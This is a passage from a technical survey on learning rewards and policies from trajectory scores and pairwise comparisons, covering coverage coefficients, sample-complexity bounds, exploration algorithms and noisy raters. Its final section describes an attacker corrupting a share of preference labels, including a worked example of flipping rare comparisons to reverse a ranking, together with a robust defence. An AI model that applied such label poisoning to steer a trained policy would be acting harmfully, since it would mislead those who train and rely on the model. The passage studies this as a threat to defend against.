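3. Along a logged trajectory, *G* differs from its average by the sum of the advantages of the actions taken, plus terms for chance in the environment. Because μ is Markov, each of these terms averages zero whatever happened earlier. The terms are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up, so Var_μ(G) is at least the sum over steps of the average squared advantage under μ.
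4. The average squared advantage at a step is at most C_step times as large under π as under μ. The square of a sum of *H* averages is at most *H* times the sum of the average squares, which gives the bound.

Step 3 fails for the two-trajectory log, where the second action depends on the first. Suppose the model overrates left, relative to right, by 1 at both steps. When coin tosses choose the actions, Var_μ(G) is 0.5. For the policy that always goes left, the squared difference on the left-hand side is 1, within the bound of 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. In the two-trajectory log, the squared difference is still 1, but the variance is 0, so the bound is 0 and does not hold.

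### Pooled logs and states that record the past

Two Markov policies can produce a log that neither could produce alone. If one policy always goes left and then right, and another always goes right and then left, pooling their trajectories gives exactly the two-trajectory log. Many comparison datasets pool trajectories from different policies in this way. For instance, Christiano and colleagues collected clips from a policy that kept changing during training.

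Pooling does no serious harm if one of the policies covers the comparator by itself. If that policy produced a share *w* of the trajectories, the variance of *G* in the pool is at least *w* times the variance of *G* under that policy, so the bound grows by a factor of at most 1/w. A little independent randomness in each policy can also prevent serious harm. If each of the two policies took a uniformly random action 10% of the time, the first would go left at the second step 5% of the time, and its C_step for always going left would be 20 instead of infinite.

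A similar result holds for comparisons between two different policies, such as old and new versions of a program. If the two trajectories in each pair are independent, only one of the policies needs to be a Markov policy with good coverage of the comparator, because adding an independent trajectory cannot reduce the variance of the difference.

The lemma is much less useful when the state includes everything that has happened. In the two-step task, if the state included the first action, a Markov policy could produce the two-trajectory log. But the log would then be missing a state-action pair, going left after already having gone left, so C_step would be infinite too. The same problem affects language models that choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because their state includes all the text so far. As Jia and colleagues note, C_step is then essentially the same as C_traj.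 The lemma helps more in robot control, where many different paths lead to the same positions and speeds.

They also apply the lemma to direct preference optimisation in environments with deterministic transitions, and again get a bound that depends on C_step. That theorem still assumes a limit on how much any candidate policy's probability for a whole trajectory can differ from the reference policy's.

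### The price of one label per trajectory

Good per-step coverage makes learning from whole-trajectory labels possible, but not free. Ren and Xie measure the cost with an algorithm they call OPAC, for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic. It starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and alternates between two operations:

1. Choose a reward model and a value function together. The reward model should fit the trajectory labels, and the value function should have a small TD error under that reward model. To be pessimistic, the value function should also rate the current policy's actions as low as possible relative to the logged ones.
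2. Make the actions with higher values more probable.

For comparisons, the logistic loss replaces the squared error on the labels, and nothing else changes. The table shows how many trajectories are needed to reach a suboptimality of ε when C_step is fixed and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

| Label | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| A reward at every step | at least of order H³/ε² |
| One score per trajectory | of order H⁴/ε² |
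| One comparison per pair | of order H⁴/ε², times a factor that depends on the judge |

The first row gives an earlier lower bound, which known algorithms reach in problems with few states. At a horizon of 100, learning from one score per trajectory would therefore require about 100 times as much data as learning from per-step rewards.

To prove that H⁴/ε² is necessary, Ren and Xie use a chain of *H* steps with two actions at each. One action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the logging policy chooses between them with equal probability. There are no transitions to learn and C_step is only 2, so the difficulty isn't due to the environment or poor coverage. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of *H* to compressing *H* rewards into one label.

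That explanation leaves out the noise in the label. In their construction, each trajectory's label is either *H* or 0, with the probability of *H* set so that the label's average equals the trajectory's true reward. This is the noisiest possible label between 0 and *H* with that average. The effect is easy to calculate for a chain of ten steps with Δ = 0.1, where the learner wants to estimate each step's reward gap with a standard error of 0.05.

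| What the learner observes | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| A reward of 1 or 0 at every step | 400 trajectories |
| Only the sum of those ten rewards | 4,000 trajectories |
| One label of 10 or 0 with the same average | 40,000 trajectories |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of average total reward | 3,200 comparisons |

Adding up the rewards multiplies the amount of data needed by 10, and using the all-or-nothing label multiplies it by 10 again. If the label gave the average total without noise, the learner would need only 11 suitably varied trajectories, because it would be solving linear equations with 11 unknowns. Comparisons need less data here than the all-or-nothing label because the noise in a Bradley–Terry judge's choices does not grow with the horizon.

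Ren and Xie describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. One of these factors is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward models and policies. The chain has 2^H possible reward functions, so this logarithm is proportional to *H*. When it is included, OPAC's guarantee for the chain is closer to H⁵/ε², so the exact number of whole-trajectory labels needed is less settled than "matching" implies. The lower bound still holds, and it is enough to show that a single whole-trajectory label can be much less informative than per-step rewards.

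### How the constants for comparisons grow

The factor that depends on the judge can be much larger than the difference between H³ and H⁴. Ren and Xie use the Bradley–Terry model with every reward gap multiplied by γ, a measure of how consistent the judge is. They treat γ as fixed, so their main theorem has the same leading dependence on *H* for comparisons as for scores, "up to preference-model constants". An appendix defines the more important of these constants as

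α = (γ²/2) × p(1 − p), evaluated at a reward gap of *H*

The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1 + 1/α. With γ = 1, this factor is about 300 at a horizon of 5, 44,000 at a horizon of 10 and 970 million at a horizon of 20. For large γH, it grows like exp(γH). A second constant grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to γH.

Assuming that judges become less sensitive as trajectories get longer avoids the exponential growth. If γ is 1/H, so that γH stays at 1, then 1/α is about 10H², and the bound on the number of comparisons grows like H⁶ instead of H⁴. Under either assumption, the quantities treated as constants depend on the horizon.

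The factor of exp(γH) still improves on earlier results. For total rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 1, it gives the 44,000 above. The equivalent factor is about 485 million in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for FREEHAND, and exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷, in Jia and colleagues' theorem for comparisons. Ren and Xie avoid the squaring in FREEHAND's factor by accounting for the low noise in very predictable comparisons. Jia and colleagues regard exponential growth as fundamental to the Bradley–Terry model, but they support this by citing other upper bounds that contain it, which does not show that it is unavoidable.

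### When every step has to succeed

The guarantees above that depend on C_step all assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. Many tasks don't fit this assumption. For example, a single invalid step makes a mathematical proof invalid, however good the other steps are.

For example, a lock might have *H* dials, each with two settings, and open only if every dial is right. The log contains random attempts and records only whether each one opened the lock. Each setting of each dial appears half the time, so C_step is 2. But with 20 dials, a log of 1,000 attempts has only about a 0.1% chance of containing the right combination. Without it, the learner can do little more than rule out the combinations that failed. Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind, an average suboptimality below 1/8 can require more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 262,000 for 20 dials.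 If the log recorded which dials were right, one attempt would be enough to work out the combination, because each wrong dial has only one other setting.

If a judge sees only whether the lock opened, comparing two trajectories is no better than recording the outcome of each. Nearly every pair consists of two failures, which give the judge no reason to prefer either.

The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma does not apply because success is a product of the steps' results, not a sum. Adding to the state a record of whether every dial so far was right would turn success into an ordinary reward at the last step. But the log would then contain the final winning state and action only once in 2^H attempts, so C_step would be 2^H.

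The barrier also depends on how poor the logged policy is. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. About 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰) get every step right. If every step has one right and one wrong action, each wrong action appears in about 100 of 10,000 attempts, and all of those attempts fail, which makes the wrong action easy to identify. Random attempts provide much worse data than those of a fairly competent policy, because they rarely get every step right.

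Emadi also warns against replacing the product with a sum. Suppose policy A always gets exactly 99 steps out of 100 right, while policy B gets all 100 right half the time and 96 right the other half. A sum favours A because it averages 99 correct steps to B's 98, but A never succeeds and B succeeds half the time.

For processes that can blur the effect of early steps, Emadi proves that the information a final outcome carries about an earlier step decays exponentially with the number of steps in between. In one example, each stage of a manufacturing process retains at most 85% of this information. With 10,000 test items, final inspection can assess steps up to about 47 stages before the end. Testing ten times as many items would extend that range by only about 14 stages. An intermediate inspection restarts the decay, and evenly spaced inspections work best if all stages blur the signal equally.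 Emadi notes that this result does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because the concentrability coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon in these processes.

A faint signal about an early step isn't a serious problem for the logged policy if that step barely changes its chance of success. But the same step may matter a great deal to a better policy that makes fewer mistakes later.

Ren and Xie find other scoring rules, between sums and products, for which a learner needs only a polynomial number of trajectories. Their condition uses two coefficients. One measures how strongly a trajectory's score hides differences between the steps' rewards, and it is at least 5,120 for a lock with ten dials.

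### Comparing single actions by their long-run value

Comparing two actions in the same state avoids the problem of dividing credit among steps. In the two-step task, asking a judge whether left or right is better at each step would reveal x₁ and x₂ separately, even if the program had produced only the two logged trajectories.

However, the judge must look beyond the immediate reward, as in the earlier queen sacrifice example. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of choosing action *a* over action *b* depends on Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b), where Q\* is the optimal Q-function. People may or may not judge actions this way. Under this assumption, the judge does the value estimation that TD learning would otherwise do. The learner fits a model of these differences at each step by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest score. It does not need bootstrapping, Bellman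 completeness or a model of the environment.

Comparing single actions is much more demanding for the judge, who has to know how well an expert could continue from each action. If judges instead imagine the current policy continuing, the greedy policy will improve on the current one but may still be far from optimal.

The fitted scores are long-run values, so adding them up as if they were rewards is a mistake. Suppose a program can either earn 1 immediately and nothing in the next two steps, or wait for two steps and earn 0.6 at the third. The Q-values are 1, 0 and 0 along the first path, for a total of 1. Along the second they are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, for a total of 1.8, because each step counts the same future reward again. A policy trained to maximise this total would wait and earn 0.4 less. Jia and colleagues prove that using a policy's Q-function as the reward can lose at least a third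 of the largest possible return. They also prove that using any policy's advantage function as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the example, the program has no choices after the first step, so the later advantages are 0 and the sum correctly favours the immediate reward.

Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories can greatly reduce the exponential factor in the theorems, because the factor then depends on the largest advantage an action can have rather than the largest total reward. If a 50-step task has total rewards of up to 50, but no single action changes the expected return by more than 2, Zhan and colleagues' factor κ² falls from about 10⁴³ to about 90.

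Their guarantee has two further conditions. One is a soft margin, which limits how often the optimal policy reaches a state where another action is almost as good as the best one. The probability of a gap between 0 and α must be at most (α/α₀)^β, for some positive constants α₀ and β. Near-ties matter because the data may cover only the states that the optimal policy visits, and an almost equally good action can lead to other states, where the learner has no reliable scores. The number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε³ if β is 1, 1/ε² if β is 2, and 1/ε if there is always a clear gap between the best action and the rest.

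The other condition concerns coverage. Zhan and colleagues show that their coverage coefficient is at most the product of three factors:

- how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the data do;
- how much more often the optimal policy takes any action than the first action in the comparisons does;
- 1/|A| divided by the lowest probability, in any state, with which any action appears as the second action, where |A| is the number of actions.

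The first two factors only require the data to cover the optimal policy. This is a weaker requirement than in Zhu and colleagues' earlier result for action comparisons, which needed the data to cover the whole state space. But the third factor requires the second action in the comparisons to range over every available action. This factor is 1 if the second action is chosen uniformly at random. With ten actions, it is 100 if one of them appears as the second action only 0.1% of the time, and infinite if one never appears. The bound also contains a separate factor of |A|, so it gives no guarantee for continuous actions such as the torque on a robot's joint.

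A single overrated action can mislead a greedy learner, as in the example with answers A, B and C, and the algorithm includes no pessimism to prevent this. Zhan and colleagues consider the condition mild because whoever collects the comparisons can choose which actions to show the judge, though not which states the program reaches. That is reasonable for someone designing a new dataset, but an existing dataset that leaves most actions untested does not meet the condition, however well its judges estimate long-run value.

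## Collecting comparisons while the policy is learning

An online learner can correct an overrated action by trying it. If answer C wins its first comparison with A by luck, as in the earlier example, it will lose most of the later ones and its fitted reward will fall.

A greedy policy doesn't correct the opposite mistake, underrating a good action. If C's true reward were 1 higher than A's, C would still lose its first comparison with A 27% of the time, and the policy would then never pick C again. Much of the theory of online learning therefore concerns deliberate exploration, which means trying actions because their rewards are uncertain.

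### The preference-to-reward interface

Wang and colleagues leave the exploration to existing algorithms. They place an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which explores as usual and receives a number whenever it expects a reward. The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference.
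2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every plausible reward function *r*.
3. If these values all lie within 2ε₀ of one another, return any of them without asking a rater.
4. Otherwise, ask for *m* comparisons between τ and τ₀, convert the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting the link function, and return that gap.
5. Discard every reward function whose total squared error on the gaps measured so far is above a small limit.

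Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, both of which are 0 in τ₀. The first trajectory has features (1, 0). The plausible reward functions disagree about its reward, so raters compare it with τ₀. It wins 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1, so the first feature's weight is about 1. Every remaining reward function then gives a trajectory with features (0.5, 0) a reward of about 0.5, so raters don't need to compare it. The remaining functions still disagree about a trajectory with features (1, 1), so raters compare that one with τ₀ too. If it wins 62% of the time, the gap is 0.5 and the second weight is about −0.5. The interface can now score any number of similar trajectories without more comparisons.

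Theorem 4 of the paper concerns any algorithm that finds a policy with suboptimality ε from a certain number of samples, even when every reward is off by up to g(ε). With the interface, the algorithm needs no more samples than before. The number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α² g(ε)²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps, and *d* is the eluder dimension, which is roughly how many times a new trajectory can surprise a learner that has measured all the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is about the number of features. One factor of *d* counts the trajectories that need raters. The other comes from *m*, which has to grow with *d* to keep the total error within the limit in step 5.

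Learning from comparisons therefore requires no extra interaction with the environment, but it can require a lot of human work. For tasks with *S* states and *A* actions, in which raters compare the immediate rewards of single steps, the paper gives bounds of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 100 state-action pairs, ten steps and reward gaps of at most 1, the bound on comparisons is about 260 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof also requires *m* independent answers to the same question, which a single rater who remembers the previous answer can't provide.

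Wang and colleagues also give a version that modifies the reinforcement learning algorithm itself and collects one comparison per round. In one class of problems, the number of comparisons then grows with *d* rather than *d*³, but it also depends on how hard the environment's dynamics are to learn. They advise against learning the whole reward function before starting reinforcement learning. Without a good existing dataset, the learner would first have to reach all the relevant states, which is at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

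### Coverability

If raters compare whole trajectories, the interface returns one number per trajectory, so the algorithm behind it must be able to learn from such numbers. Theorem 4 doesn't address whether that is harder than learning from a reward at every step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study this question using a quantity called coverability:

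C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h and (s, a) of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

C_cov is the all-policy concentrability coefficient of the best possible dataset. An offline learner is limited to the μ that produced its data, while C_cov depends only on the environment and the policies under consideration. It is never larger than the number of state-action pairs. In the earlier tree with four actions and ten steps, it is about a million.

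In each round, the algorithm optimistically chooses a reward model and a value function that together fit the trajectory labels, have a small TD error and predict a high return. It then follows the corresponding greedy policy for the first *h* steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each *h* from 1 to *H*. If the predicted return was too high, the new data will increase the pair's error, making the algorithm less likely to choose it again.

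When total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs on the order of C_cov · d · H³/ε² trajectories, where *d* now measures the size of the function classes. This is about *H* times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with per-step rewards. Like Ren and Xie's offline analysis, the proof requires Bellman completeness for every candidate reward function. A simpler version for deterministic environments does not require it.

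The paper gives the same rate for comparisons but leaves out a constant that depends on the judge. In the proof, this constant is 4e^(2β)/β², where β is the largest reward gap on the Bradley–Terry scale. At β = 10, the constant is about 19 million.

### A two-step task with an exponential gap

A task with very high coverability can still be easy if its rewards have a simple form. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that whole-trajectory labels can hide that form completely. In their example, the environment has a secret direction *v*, a vector of length 1 with *d* entries. The program's first action is to pick a direction *a* from a long list that includes *v*, and its second action has no effect. The average rewards are

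- step 1: (1 + a · v + bonus) / 3
- step 2: (1 − a · v) / 3

The bonus is 1/3 if the program picks *v* and 0 otherwise.

If the learner sees the reward at each step, it can find *v* by linear regression in on the order of d²/ε² episodes, because the step 2 reward changes in proportion to a · v. If it sees only the total, a · v cancels. The total is 2/3 for every direction except *v*, where it is 7/9, so the learner can only try directions one at a time. The list can contain about 640 million directions when each has 100 entries. Any learner that observes only totals needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with *d*.

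The theorem covers scalar totals, but comparing whole trajectories would be no better. If neither trajectory picks *v*, their totals are equal and the judges prefer each one half the time. The preference-to-reward interface doesn't help either, because the algorithm it relies on would already need exponentially many totals. Rewards that cancel exactly are contrived, but the example rules out any general guarantee that whole-trajectory labels are nearly as good as per-step rewards.

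### Fitting the reward model before exploring

An obvious way to learn online is to fit a reward model to the labels so far, explore as if it were correct, and repeat. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example in which this never finds the best policy. The task has two steps and two actions, and only the second action matters. The learner considers two reward models:

| Reward model | Step 1 | Step 2, action 1 | Step 2, action 2 | Total, action 1 | Total, action 2 |
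|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Until the program tries action 1 at the second step, both models fit every observed total perfectly. If the fitting procedure picks the false model, action 2 looks better, so the program takes it and learns nothing new. Optimism about values doesn't help once the reward model is fixed.

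Choosing the reward model and the value function together solves the problem. The true model predicts a total of 0.40 and the false one 0.39, so once an optimistic learner has enough data to rule out value functions that fit badly, it picks the true model and tries action 1. The resulting total of 0.40 then rules out the false model.

The failure lowers the reward by only 0.01, and it happens only if the fitting procedure breaks the tie the wrong way every time. A policy with some randomness would also try action 1 eventually. But over long horizons, random variation may take far too long to produce the one sequence of actions that would reveal the error.

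### Exploration without the exponential factor

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes how the guarantees of exploration algorithms for language models change when the algorithms receive scores instead of comparisons. For example, XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to direct preference optimisation, has a guarantee with a factor exponential in the reward range R_max when it learns from comparisons. The dependence on R_max becomes polynomial when XPO receives scores and fits reward differences by squared error instead of logistic loss. The paper also introduces SpannerSampling, an algorithm designed for scores, whose guarantee gains an exponential factor when it is adapted to comparisons.

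Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this large penalty to the choice of opponent rather than to the use of comparisons itself. SpannerSampling draws one answer in each pair from the starting model. Wang and colleagues compare everything with one random trajectory, and Chen, Jia and colleagues compare everything with a fixed reference policy. If the opponent is weak, every decent answer beats it almost every time.

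Suppose the opponent has a reward of 0, the current best answer has a reward of 8, and a better answer has a reward of 9. The two answers would beat the opponent 99.97% and 99.99% of the time. To estimate the gap between the two answers' rewards with a standard error of 0.5, the learner would need about 44,000 comparisons of each answer with the opponent, or about 20 comparisons of the two answers with each other.

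Chen, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps improving the opponent. It looks for a policy that beats the current opponent as often as possible, makes that policy the new opponent, and repeats this about R_max times. Its exploration bonus favours answers that might have a high win rate rather than a high reward.

Win rates against a weak opponent can't rank the best answers, but a policy that nearly always wins must still be better than the opponent by a fixed amount. The opponent therefore improves each time. Once the policy's answer *y* is at most 1 better than the opponent's answer y′, their Lemma 4.1 gives

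r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [ P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ]

where y\* is the best answer. A small shortfall in win rate then guarantees a small shortfall in reward, and the conversion factor is proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it. In effect, the successive opponents serve as intermediate actions, which make a large reward gap easier to measure.

The resulting bound on the number of comparisons is of order d · R_max⁷ · log|R|/ε², where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The main theorem assumes that the probability of each preference is linear in known features, though an appendix extends it. R_max⁷ exceeds e^(R_max) until R_max is about 21.5, so for moderate reward ranges the bound is not necessarily smaller than every exponential bound.

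A small test on language models fits the explanation. After two rounds, policies trained against a current opponent and against the starting model beat the starting model almost equally often (86.95% and 86.83%), but those trained against the current opponent had a higher average reward (−3.35 versus −4.09).

### How coverage improves during on-policy training

Many practical systems use no exploration bonus and collect new comparisons from the latest policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why even this can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. The target is the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A policy closer to this target produces answers that are more informative about it, so each update improves the data for the next one.

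They analyse direct preference optimisation with a fresh batch of *n* comparisons in each round. If *r* is the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, the error bound follows the recursion

r_next² = (c/n) · C(r)

where *c* is roughly constant and C(r) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance *r*. A crude upper bound on C(r) is e^(2r). With this bound, a starting distance of 3 and c/n = 0.01, the recursion gives:

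| Batch | Coverage coefficient while sampling | Error bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would give an error of 1.00. Reducing the error to 0.12 would take about 265 such batches.

Kim and colleagues also prove that any method using only comparisons sampled from the starting policy can need at least on the order of *C*/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where *C* is the coverage coefficient at the start. On-policy learning needs about *C* · log(1/ε) or *R*²/ε², whichever is larger, where *R* is the largest possible starting distance. It reduces the number of comparisons most when the starting coverage is poor and the required accuracy is high.

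The first batch still has to be large enough. In the example, batches smaller than about 45% of the assumed size would not improve the error bound after the first round. The analysis also assumes that the rewards stay bounded, which limits an exponential factor from the Bradley–Terry model.

On-policy sampling can still miss an excellent answer if the starting model almost never gives it. According to Foster and colleagues, a purely on-policy method can need about as many labels as the coverage coefficient. Active exploration can reduce the number of labels, but not the computation. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling from the model must either draw about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on the training penalty, or request labels for a sizeable share of all possible answers. If the model gives the only good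 answer once in a million attempts, the program may have to generate about a million answers to find it, although people don't have to read them all.

### Choosing which pairs to label

SpannerSampling starts by generating many pairs of answers and requests labels only when

‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ₁ − φ₂)‖ > ν

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the answers' features, Σ summarises the feature differences in the pairs labelled so far, plus a small constant term, and ν is a threshold. This norm is essentially the coverage norm used as a penalty in pessimism. After *n* labelled pairs that differ by one unit in the same direction, the norm for another such pair is about 1/√n. With ν = 0.1, the learner stops collecting labels for that direction after roughly 100. The number of labels in this phase depends on the number of features and on ν, not on how many pairs the program generates.

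*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same norm as a bonus. Its algorithm, DEPO, adds the bonus to the predicted reward gap before converting the gap into a win probability, so poorly measured differences look more attractive. The bound on regret, the total shortfall in win rate during training, is tighter when the comparisons vary in every feature direction, but it still contains an exponential factor.

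They also measured how widely the collected comparisons spread over a 512-dimensional feature space. The ten most prominent directions accounted for 59% of the variation with DEPO and 69% with ordinary on-policy direct preference optimisation. The effective dimension, a second measure of spread, was 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for the ordinary method. The two sets of figures can't both be right under the paper's definitions, because if ten directions account for 69% of the variation, the effective dimension is at most 21, or 4% of 512. Both measures do show a wider spread for DEPO.

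A learner can apply the same norm to a fixed pool of unlabelled pairs. Suppose the two answers differ in length in only 100 of a pool's 10,000 pairs. A random sample of 200 pairs would include about two that show the effect of length, whereas a learner using the norm could request labels for all 100. If the pool contains answers from two groups that judges have never compared with each other, the learner can also pair answers across the groups.

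Kim and colleagues choose part of the data before training starts. They compute a distribution over prompts and answers that keeps the largest coverage norm small, then draw half of each batch from it and half from the current policy. Two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target. However, the method requires a separate calculation for every prompt and the freedom to show raters any answer, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for all possible texts.

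Selecting comparisons from a pool can't help when the pool lacks the necessary behaviour. The earlier log contained only (left, right) and (right, left), so there was just one informative pair to ask about. A learner with a model of the environment could instead simulate (left, left) and (right, right) and have raters compare those.

Wang and colleagues exclude this option from their analysis and compare only trajectories that the program has actually produced, because people may find artificial ones hard to judge. A model learned from a log is also least reliable for actions missing from that log. A rater's choice between two simulated trajectories still provides evidence about the reward, but not about whether the real environment would produce either trajectory.

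## When raters are noisy, inconsistent or disagree

Most of the guarantees so far assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Raters depart from it when they are careless, misinformed or dishonest, when they judge something other than total reward, and when they disagree with one another. Raters who never make a mistake also depart from it, because the model gives the worse option some chance of being chosen.

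### A rater who never errs

Suppose a task has three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and x, where x is greater than 1. One action always leads to the outcome worth 1. The other leads to the outcome worth 0 or the one worth x, with equal probability. The second action is better if x is 3, because it averages 1.5, but worse if x is 1.5, because it averages 0.75. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks x above 1 and 1 above 0 in both cases, so the learner can't tell from these comparisons which action to take.

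If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of their mistakes could be used to tell whether x is 3 or 1.5. The outcome worth x would beat the outcome worth 1 in 88% of comparisons if x is 3, and in 62% if x is 1.5. About 50 comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two cases roughly 98% of the time.

Wang and colleagues use the same idea to prove their Lemma 3, which states that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the slope of the link function has no lower bound. In their proof, the rewards of the three outcomes are either (0.5, 0, −1) or (1, 0, −0.5). An even chance of the best or worst outcome has an expected reward of −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, while the middle outcome has a reward of 0 in both.

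A fitted reward model still gives an answer, but it depends on the dataset. If the rewards have a symmetric cap and raters compare every pair equally often, the fit puts the middle outcome exactly halfway between the best and worst ones, whatever x is, so the gamble and the sure outcome look equally good. If raters compare the middle outcome with the best one nine times as often as with the worst one, the fit widens the gap between the middle and best outcomes. With a high cap, the middle outcome is then about 1.1 below the halfway point, and the gamble looks better.

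Noise helps only if the error rate depends on the reward gap. If a rater picks the wrong outcome 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the better outcome in every pair wins 90% of the time, and the middle outcome's learned reward again ends up halfway between the other two.

Raters could compare the two actions directly instead of their outcomes, but they would have to work out the gamble's average result themselves.

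### An unknown link function

Lemma 2 concerns a learner that knows the win rates exactly but does not know which of two link functions produced them. One is the logistic function. The other rises in a straight line for small reward gaps and flattens for gaps above 0.3. Both fit the same three win rates:

| Comparison | Win rate | Reward gap, logistic link | Reward gap, second link |
|---|---|---|---|
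| Best against middle | 70% | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Middle against worst | 80% | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| Best against worst | 90.3% | 2.233 | 0.5 |

Consider a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. Relative to the middle outcome, it is worth −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the second link, so the better choice depends on the link. (The published proof swaps these probabilities, which makes the gamble worse than the middle outcome under both links.) The conflict arises only if the chance of the best outcome is between 60% and 62%, and the wrong choice is only slightly worse. The lemma rules out a general guarantee, but this example doesn't show that the usual logistic assumption leads to large losses.

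Scalar ratings from people have a similar weakness, because a person's scale may be uneven. A rater who reports the square root of each reward would score the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 1 and 1.73. The gamble would then average 0.87, and the learner would wrongly prefer the sure outcome. Points from a game engine avoid this problem because they are the rewards themselves.

### Accidental slips

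If a Bradley–Terry rater accidentally presses the wrong key 10% of the time, a learner that doesn't allow for this will underestimate large reward gaps more than small ones. It will fit a gap of 1 as 0.78 and a gap of 5 as 2.1. This can reverse a decision. An action with a 25% chance of gaining 5 and a 75% chance of losing 1 is worth +0.5 on average, but with the fitted gaps it appears to be worth −0.05. More comparisons won't correct the error, but a learner that knows the slip rate can build it into the link function.

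Slips do less harm to scalar ratings than to comparisons. If a rater accidentally gives 10% of scores the wrong sign, every gap between average scores shrinks by 20%, which doesn't change any decision between gambles. But a single mistyped score can be very far from the truth, whereas a slip in a comparison can only reverse one choice.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how such faults affect trained policies. Their benchmark replaces human raters with simulated ones that know the true reward:

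| Simulated rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Bradley–Terry | Picks the better clip more reliably when the gap is larger |
| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to compare two clips that both score badly |
| Tying | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

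For the short-sighted rater, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The researchers trained PEBBLE and a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Both methods often did poorly with the mistaken rater and with the Bradley–Terry rater. The poor results with the Bradley–Terry rater are more likely due to having too few comparisons to average out the noise than to a wrong assumption about the rater, since both methods fit a Bradley–Terry model.

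On harder tasks such as four-legged walking, the tying and skipping raters were more useful than the perfect one. Ties might help because, as in the three-outcome example, they show that two rewards are close, while a perfect rater's choice shows only which is higher. On four-legged walking, selecting pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain also worked better than selecting pairs at random, even though the tying rater called more of those pairs ties.

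Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to predict each choice with 95% confidence instead of 100%. It made little difference with the mistaken rater.

### Corrupted labels

Someone who wants to influence a policy can choose which labels to falsify. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and change the trajectories as well as the choices in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons.

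Their reward model ignores the comparisons that are hardest to explain. Starting from an initial guess at the reward weights, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Keep the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the current weights make most probable.
2. Refit the weights to those comparisons by maximum likelihood.

It stops when the fit barely improves. The learner then builds a confidence set around the weights and chooses a pessimistic policy using an offline reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data.

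The damage the attacker can do depends on coverage. The table shows how the bounds on suboptimality grow with ε, ignoring all other factors.

| Coverage | Growth of the bound | Value when ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction is well covered | roughly ε | 0.01 |
| The data cover the comparator policy, first method | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| The data cover the comparator policy under a different measure, second method | √ε | 0.10 |

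Collecting more data doesn't remove these terms if the attacker can still change the same share of it. With the second method, reducing corruption a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold.

An attacker can do the most harm by changing the labels of rare comparisons. For example, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons might include only 100 between answers A and C. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins about 73 of these. An attacker who can change 1% of the labels could reverse 60 of A's wins, leaving C with 87 wins out of 100. If A–C comparisons made up a third of the dataset, changing 100 labels would shift A's win rate by only three percentage points.

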